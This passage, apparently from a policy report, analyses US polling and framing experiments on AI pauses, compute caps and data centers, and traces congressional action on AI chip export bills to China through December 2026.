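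These questions mention only slower development or a lost lead as downsides of caution. A question that mentioned a delayed cancer treatment or a Chinese military advantage might well get a different answer, and opponents of a real bill would publicize those downsides.

### Pausing the most powerful systems

Several pollsters have asked about stopping AI development altogether. They include the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Verasight, in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). An older poll by the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) tested how much the results of earlier polls depended on their wording.

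| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research, after reading that technology leaders disagree | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds support |
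| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep pace, 5% faster |
| CNBC, from UA.News, October 2026 | Pause until Congress adopts rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |

Support for a pause was highest when the question gave no argument against it. Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed", which gives the idea some authority, and mentioned no experts who opposed it. Rethink Priorities added a short opposing view and found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% in the YouGov polls it was trying to replicate. One of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support, so the added view may not explain the whole difference.

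Offering a middle option had a larger effect. When Quinnipiac let respondents choose to slow AI down, only 30% wanted to stop it, although 77% wanted it slowed or stopped. A politician could fairly cite this poll as evidence that the public wants slower development, but not that most people want a halt.

Fear of losing control of AI is common but isn't people's main concern. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI breaking into secure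 computer systems. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%).

### Caps on power, and exports of chips

Governments would need a way to enforce a pause, such as the compute caps and chip registries described earlier, but the poll questions about a pause don't mention enforcement. An Ohio Northern University poll in October 2026 came closer to asking about a compute cap. It found that 57% of adults in Ohio supported "legal restrictions and megawatt caps" on very large data centers and 55% opposed construction in their own community. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives the results without the sample size or the full question.

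A cap on megawatts is only loosely related to a cap on training compute. It would limit the number of chips at one site, but a company could build several sites or train for longer. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example draws more than 25 megawatts, and a cap set to protect the local grid might allow or forbid it regardless of what the chips were doing. The university's Keith Durkin attributes the opposition mainly to electric bills and fear of an unreliable grid, and doesn't mention dangerous AI. The question also combines caps with other legal restrictions, so the 57% may include people who want only one of them.

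Evidence on chip exports is just as indirect. Swartz reports that most of the 2,299 registered voters in a March 2025 Change Research poll wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and to slow China's progress. Export controls are meant to serve those goals, but support for the goals doesn't show that voters would accept lost sales for American chipmakers or a tracking requirement on every exported chip.

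### How firm these opinions are

Few people had considered a pause on AI before pollsters asked them about it. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions on such an unfamiliar topic might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. The research group AI Impacts reviewed surveys from that period and found that answers could vary greatly with the question. When one pollster offered a choice between speeding AI up, slowing it down and keeping the current pace, 33% wanted it slower. When another asked whether unchecked AI or excessive regulation was the bigger risk, 75% chose unchecked AI. Some answers may not be serious. In three surveys, between 6% and 22% of people agreed that AI was already smarter than humans.

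People have had longer to think about data centers, but a single fact can still change many of their answers. In *Data Centers* (2026), the policy organization Rainey Center reports that net support rose 31 points when it told voters that modern data centers recycle their water. The pollster chose the fact and voters heard no counterargument, so the effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign. Experiments that randomly vary the wording can measure such effects more reliably.

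Sampling adds a different kind of error. Gallup and Quinnipiac call telephone numbers at random, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used an online panel whose members the pollster selects at random. Rethink Priorities used Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education, party and other traits. Weighting can correct for having too many young people in the sample, but not for a trait that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. The published margin of error doesn't cover that problem or the effects of wording. It is also larger for subgroups, so the one-point difference between Democrats and independents in Gallup's March poll is too small to show that the two groups differ.

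The greatest difficulty for supporters of early limits is that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026, more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living and jobs. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but Quinnipiac asked about AI alone. A voter can prefer the more cautious candidate on AI and still vote for the other one because of grocery prices.

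Data centers may affect more votes, because people can see the building and the electricity bill. FOX 2 Detroit cites a Pew finding that 58% of adults dislike politicians who support building data centers near their homes. It's unclear which party would benefit. Voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac's September poll, but Republicans led by 42% to 40% on data centers in that month's Times/Siena poll. CNBC found in October that 32% trusted Democrats on the expansion of data centers, 24% trusted Republicans, and 27% trusted neither party.

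## What experiments on wording and framing have found

A frame is the consideration a speaker puts first when describing a proposal, such as safety, jobs or rivalry with China. Researchers test a frame by showing it to some people and not to others. Comparing two polls can't show how much their wording matters, because their samples and dates may also differ, but a framing experiment removes those differences.

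### How a framing experiment works

Suppose a researcher tests whether a warning about electricity bills raises support for a data-center ban. The researcher randomly assigns 1,000 people to read either the warning or nothing, then asks everyone the same question. If 60% of those who read the warning support the ban, compared with 50% of the others, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, income and everything else, so only the warning or chance can explain the gap. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points either way.

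Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is called statistically significant. A team that measures 20 outcomes can expect about one to pass that test by luck even if the message had no effect, so many teams preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses before they collect data.

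Some studies of persuasion have no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk before and after it. If their answers changed, the talk may have persuaded them, or they may have thought harder the second time. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unlikely to be typical voters.

Other pollsters ask people which arguments persuade them. The Rainey Center read voters eight arguments for data centers and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. Arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation scored higher than one about China. But a voter who already supports data centers may answer "more likely" to every argument, so the scores partly measure existing support.

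### Why support for a ban fell from 57% to 38%

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organization, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose not to allow new data centers in their community, compared with 38% when the alternative was a data center with "AI guardrails" (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026).

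| Subject | Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centers | Do not allow them, or allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Local data centers | Allow them with guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% to 6% | 20% |
| Local data centers | Allow them with guardrails, or do not allow them | 47% to 38% | 15% |
| Advanced AI | Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
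| Advanced AI | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Advanced AI | Guardrails, or the temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

The published documents don't indicate that the AI Policy Institute randomly assigned people to different data-center questions. *AI Toplines* (2026), which lists every question and its results, gives a separate number of respondents when only part of the sample answered, such as 823 for the question about people's choice in the 2024 election. It gives none for the data-center questions, so all 1,007 people probably answered all three. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample receive different wordings, but connects them with questions about federal oversight.

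If the same people answered both questions, differences between groups of people cannot explain the 19-point gap, but earlier questions might. In the published order, voters considered bioweapons and loss of control, then chose between guardrails and no rules, and then chose between guardrails and a ban. Some may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Putting each question to a different random half of the sample would have removed that influence. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with half the sample answering each question, the margin of error on the gap would be only about 8 points after allowing for the weighting.

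The two questions also offer different policies, a more basic problem that random assignment would not solve. A voter who likes a data center with guardrails best and one without rules least would choose the ban in the first question and guardrails in the other, without changing their mind. The gap shows that many people prefer a regulated data center to none, but not that a message about guardrails would persuade anyone.

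The institute also said in its release that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a data center with guardrails, but the question behind those figures didn't offer a ban. When voters could choose a ban, Republicans preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly at 44% and independents split 42% to 41%. The lead for guardrails therefore came almost entirely from Republicans.

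The guardrails in the question covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but not water or electricity, the local burdens that opponents mentioned most often to Gallup. Voters may have liked one item on the list or simply welcomed a compromise. Local officials might be unable to offer that compromise, since they usually control land and permits rather than how a company trains its models.

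The results for advanced AI are more relevant to a compute cap. Support for the temporary ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails than when it was no regulation. Yet 82% of voters in the same survey agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% agreed with that statement and preferred guardrails to the ban. The two proposals differ, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Still, the results suggest that opponents could defeat a cap by offering a milder safety law, without defending unregulated AI.

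### Political statements about jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, run in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned 3,304 participants to a comparison group that read no message. The others each read one of three statements by a fictional politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

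The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points (p < 0.001), and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points (p = 0.033). Given the group sizes, each effect has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Support for particular policies did not follow this pattern. All three statements slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, although the evidence was borderline.

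Participants could also say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. In the comparison group, 45% were willing. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3 percentage points (p = 0.017), while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. A message that made people want government action therefore did not make them more willing to sign a petition for it.

Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any statement changed how many people signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

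### Beliefs change more than policy views

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans on messages about AI's energy use. Some participants read that AI saves energy and speeds the move away from fossil fuels, while others read that it uses as much energy as whole nations. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a comparison group read no message.

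Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The comparison group averaged 8.5, a slightly favorable view. The positive message raised the rating by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4 (p < 0.0001 for both).

Views on regulation changed much less. On a similar scale, the negative message raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of 41.7. The p-value was 0.027 in a one-sided test, which covers only effects in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.054 in a two-sided test, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The positive message lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not significant even in the one-sided test. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

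People can therefore come to believe that AI harms the environment without becoming much more supportive of rules against it. One possible reason is that many already favored regulation. Another is that agreeing with a fact they have just read is easier than deciding what the government should do about it.

Longer messages about AI's general dangers have also had modest effects on policy views. In a May 2024 experiment, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, or read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008). It also raised by 0.31 points (p = 0.001) their agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI applications. The article about benefits had no significant effect on either answer.

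In that experiment, the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but the comparison group did not face this test. The groups they compared may therefore have differed in patience or interest.

### Warnings about extinction and war

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment, tested single-sentence messages. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, and 59% among those who read a positive sentence. These differences are small, but one sentence is a weak test of an argument that usually takes several steps to explain.

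*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) performed worst in every demographic group. This agrees with the polls in which people worried more about jobs than about extinction. But talking about jobs may not build support for a compute cap, because a voter who is worried about jobs may prefer retraining or a tax on robots.

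*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People remained concerned about present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings, contrary to some critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract the public from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes, in a summary quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, says participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of catastrophe. Campaigners can therefore raise both kinds of risk without one reducing concern about the other, although more concern may not produce more support for a limit.

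Warnings about war have had mixed results. In 2019, the research group GovAI published a survey of American opinion in which one chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment. All participants first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead. Others read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. A comparison group read no article.

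GovAI reports that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more investment in military AI by 27%. The other two articles had little effect, including the one that paired the same warning with Hawking's appeal to use AI for everyone's good. None of the three substantially changed support for cooperation with China. The study made six comparisons (three articles and two policy statements), so there was roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if no article had any effect. The finding about Musk's warning therefore needs to be replicated.

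### International agreements

A worldwide compute cap would need support in several countries, above all the United States and China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in those two countries and in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how each feature affects the choice, even though people judge whole proposals.

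Each proposal in this experiment put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This 12-point gap is much smaller than the one in the 2025 Gallup survey on safety rules, partly because the other features also influenced each choice.

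International proposals did only about 3 points better than national ones overall. Participants in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred them, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants preferred national rules. International proposals therefore had no clear advantage in the two countries that a global cap would need most. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people favored international rules most clearly for warfare. A treaty presented as a limit on military AI might do better than one presented as general regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test a compute treaty.

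The AI Policy Institute asked Americans whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. The question included a warning that China might continue without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed, and Republicans were in favor by 49% to 33%. Shared standards are a milder proposal than a cap, and a government could join them without giving up any chips.

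### Compute limits and candidates

None of these experiments tested how different arguments affect support for a compute cap, a chip registry or location verification. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) comes closest to asking about compute, with a question about support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. But it averaged the answers with those on banning smarter-than-human AI and banning sentient machines, so the combined score doesn't show support for the data-center ban alone.

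The AI Policy Institute asked voters about restricting exports of AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. After reading an argument on each side, 64% supported restrictions and 16% opposed them. Support was 72% among Republicans and 61% among Democrats, the reverse of the party gap on local data centers. This poll is more direct evidence of views on chip exports than polls about keeping the American lead, though the question also covered software.

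In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested whether a candidate's position on AI would affect votes. Their survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal override of state AI laws, included almost 6,200 people. Each read about a candidate whose party (Democratic or Republican) and AI policy were assigned at random. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws, or speed up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers.

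Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting faster permits hurt candidates with Democratic voters, but Republicans nationally were close to neutral, and in strongly Republican states the penalty was at most very small. These results come from people saying whether they would be more or less likely to support the candidate, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers with caution. Voters also learned nothing about the candidate's views on other issues, as in Quinnipiac's poll on AI guardrails.

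In the same survey, voters reacted to five quotations about AI, shown in random order without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to use moral judgment. Only 35% agreed with the White House adviser David Sacks that the United States must remove red tape and have the most AI infrastructure, and 21% disagreed. Random order reduces the influence of one quotation on the next, but the quotations differ in subject, tone and length, so the results can't show which argument would change a voter's mind about data centers.

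### Hearing both sides, and two months later

Voters in a real campaign usually hear more than one argument. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the balanced statement, which was half optimistic and half pessimistic, still raised demand for government intervention by 4.0 points (p = 0.001), compared with 6.7 points for the pessimistic statement.

The balanced statement increased general support for intervention but made people 3.5 points less willing to sign any petition (p = 0.005), mostly because fewer chose the optimistic one. This could be a problem for supporters of a limit, who need people willing to campaign for it. However, the balanced message was a single calm statement of both sides, and two opponents attacking each other's claims might have a different effect.

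Most AI Policy Institute questions about single proposals included an argument on each side. Respondents favored mandatory safety testing before release by 71% to 13%, even though the question included opponents' warning about slower innovation and government control. The institute published no version of the question without the arguments, so nobody can tell whether they raised or lowered support.

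Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, and either event might have outweighed the effect of a short text about technology. The follow-up was also too small to rule out a lasting change of 2 or 3 points, since with about 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be around 5 points.

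## How Congress has voted on AI chips and China

The limits on AI hardware that have advanced furthest in Congress concern what China can buy, rent or build. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include three bills with such limits in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. Negotiators had dropped a similar measure from the NDAA a year earlier. The three bills could reduce foreign sales by Nvidia and other companies, but none would limit how much computing an American developer may use in the United States.

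### A cap that Congress never voted on

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped how many AI chips other countries could buy. Congress did not vote on it. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken America's lead, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed it without consulting companies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

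The rule's critics had to persuade only a new administration. A statutory limit is harder to remove because Congress has to pass another law, so lawmakers worried about China had a reason to prefer legislation.

### The measure that negotiators dropped in 2025

The GAIN AI Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required American chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to customers in the United States before selling them to China. A supporter quoted in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* said startups and small businesses shouldn't have to wait in line behind Chinese technology giants. The Senate included the measure in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which passed 77 to 20 on 9 October 2025, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

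House and Senate negotiators then left the measure out of the final text that December. Eastland reports that Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A few weeks after negotiators dropped the measure, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to the opinion piece *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times.

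Olson's theory predicts this kind of defeat. But the 77 senators voted on an entire defense bill, so the total doesn't show how many cared about chip sales. White House support also didn't decide every provision. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that the same negotiators rejected a federal override of state AI laws that President Trump wanted, and kept restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology.

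### Two lopsided committee votes

On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast. Roll Call (2026) reports that the vote was 42–2, with one member voting present, and that the White House opposed the bill.

The original House bill would treat sales of advanced chips somewhat like arms sales. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could block a licence in that time only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A determined president could therefore usually approve a sale,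 though he might have to defend it in public.

The Senate version is stricter in one respect. It would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, a generation ahead of the H200, to China and other "countries of concern." Eastland reports that Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwells from China, so this part of the bill would write his existing position into law.

On 26 March, the same committee approved the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling. *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of the bill's Republican sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga, reports a unanimous vote, and FastDemocracy's bill tracker page *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42–0. However, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The committee's announcement gives no count. The accounts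 may both be correct if members held a voice vote and then a recorded one.

The 42–2 vote is better evidence of commitment, because most of the committee's Republicans voted against the White House. But 42 members are about a tenth of the House, and a member who helps a bill out of committee can oppose it later. A vote against China can also require little commitment. On the day it approved AI OVERWATCH, the committee voted 47–0 for a bill that only commissions a report on China's AI capabilities.

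The full House has shown similar support for a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require a licence for using controlled chips over the internet if that use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. The commentator's essay *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of "National Security"* (alimcforever, 2026) reports a 369–22 House vote in January 2026 and says the Senate had not acted on the bill by mid-November. If that count is right, 94% of those voting supported a limit on what American cloud companies may rent to foreign customers.

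### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight House members, four from each party, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a later version to the House defense bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives companies more time and more ways to comply, though negotiators may have changed the wording since.

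The June version accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- Inspectors can audit or count the chips at the customer's approved site from time to time.
- An American company, its subsidiary or another firm that the Commerce Department trusts can periodically attest that all the chips are accounted for. The American company or its subsidiaries must keep secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
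- A trusted server can exchange signals with the chip to check its location, using software or firmware (the low-level code built into a device).
- The department can approve any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a restricted country.

An American cloud company with a data center abroad could therefore vouch for its own chips without any location signal. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

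| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered exports |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms |

The one-year requirement would apply only to the extent that it is consistent with the department's recommendations, so officials would largely decide how strict the law is. They could also waive the requirements under certain conditions, including if they found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

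The June version includes a clause that prevents officials from reading the bill as an order to require features that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers in place, and whether those powers could cover a kill switch is a separate legal question. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

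Under another clause, the bill does not oblige the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. The bill does not require the tamper-proof limits in Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button, but it allows the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. A registry for a global cap would also have to include chips inside the United States.

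The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly to pay the equivalent of ten employees. It also estimates that a duty to give the department information would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant burden on private business. That estimate excludes the cost of the security mechanisms because exporters of these chips already need licences. It therefore doesn't show what the bill would cost Nvidia.

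### Chipmaking machines

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, would ban sales of the most essential equipment to China and other countries of concern. Under the version headed for the defense bill, US officials would first negotiate with allies for a set period. If the allies did not adopt matching controls, the administration would apply American rules to companies abroad.

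The Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Eastland reports that a late change to the bill helped ASML and other equipment makers. An earlier version would have banned them from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the revised bill would let them do so with US permission.

The changes to all three bills fit the prediction that companies do best on technical provisions. Equipment makers kept a way to service their machines, chipmakers gained alternatives to location signals, and senators shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. Lobbying may not explain every change. A sponsor might also accept a weaker bill because the original was impractical.

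| Bill | Main requirement | Votes or approval | Outcome by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers serve American customers first | Part of a Senate defense bill that passed 77–20 | Negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress reviews chip licences; the Senate version also bans Blackwell-class sales | 42–2 in committee | Leaders agreed to add it to the NDAA |
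| Chip Security Act | Exporters verify that chips have not reached restricted countries | 42–0 in committee, though one account reports a voice vote | Leaders agreed to add it to the NDAA |
| MATCH Act | Allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines | Committee approval | Leaders agreed to add it to the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce may license use of chips over the internet | Reported as 369–22 in the House | No sign of Senate action by mid-November |

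### Why the defense bill matters

A president can block one provision of the NDAA only by vetoing the whole bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran.

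In July, the three chip bills were already close to being included in the FY 2027 defense policy bill. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a reposted news report, says they would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes prepared by the bill's leaders. But a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats objected to military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own version 219–206 on 22 July, mostly along party lines.

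These totals are weak evidence of support for the chip measures. A Democrat who supports all three could still vote against the defense bill because of Iran, and a Republican could vote for the bill without liking any of them. Kasanmascheff reports that the House version had nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed ban on sales of the most powerful chips.

For months, it was unclear whether the defense bill would include the chip bills. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft because the full Senate had not passed one. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to add the chip bills to the final package, according to Eastland, who relies on unnamed people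 who knew about the private negotiations. As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Leaders were also considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

### How much the Nvidia controversy changed

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days during a controversy that included allegations of Chinese espionage, which Beijing rejects, and questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for export violations. The Business Times reports that Huang denied in writing that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. But according to Democratic representative Gregory Meeks, Huang accepted in closed testimony on 1 December that some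 chips had reached China.

Sponsors used the controversy to press for votes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren cited the controversy in a joint statement, and that Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act, called on Congress to finish the job. By the end of the month, the Republican leader in the Senate called new limits highly probable. The episode could count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

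The controversy cannot explain why the bills existed or had support in both parties, since the committee votes and the Senate package came months earlier. Eastland reports that the text changed little during the final negotiations. The controversy more likely weakened the main opponent just as negotiators were deciding what to keep. This fits Kingdon's view that advocates with a finished bill benefit most when a policy window opens.

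The November elections are another possible explanation. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027, so Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms while they could still write them. The White House had also moved from opposing AI OVERWATCH in January to adding provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centers, though it had not endorsed the three bills. Nobody can confidently separate the effects of the elections from those of the controversy, because they came within weeks of each other. As late as 3 December, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace there was at most a 65% chance that a couple of the measures would pass.

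### Who supports the bills, and why

Republican sponsors mostly cite military rivalry with China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast says the bill is "about winning the AI Arms Race" and links AI chips to decisions about nuclear weapons. Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, present the bill as carrying out Trump's AI Action Plan, which lets Republicans support it without appearing to oppose the president. FDD Action (2026), a group that favors a hard line on China, endorsed the bill because it would make export controls more effective.

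Democratic sponsors also want to keep advanced chips from China, but some distrust the administration that enforces the controls. Warren joined Banks in demanding a security review of Nvidia's licences to sell to China. Meeks has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards a White House ballroom, which he says came months before the government approved H200 sales. These Democrats also see a larger role for Congress as a check on Trump.

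AI safety groups have adopted much of the same language. CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the Chip Security Act would keep chips from foreign adversaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, supports all three bills. Its president, Brad Carson, argues in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the bills would protect America's lead, and does not mention losing control of AI. Public statements can't show whether these groups sincerely want America to stay ahead or chose the argument most likely to persuade Congress.

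The Chip Security Act would bring customers to companies that sell shipment tracking or location checks. If those companies helped shape the Act, they could be the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. Huizenga credits "industry feedback" without naming any firms. Nvidia could also supply this kind of product, which it once resisted. A few days before Huang's public hearing on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its own tracking software.

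### Would these allies limit American developers?

The details of the chip bills suggest that many of their sponsors would object to limits on what American developers build. The June version of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States and lets officials waive its requirements in order to protect American competitiveness. The GAIN AI Act would have gone further by giving domestic developers earlier access to scarce chips.

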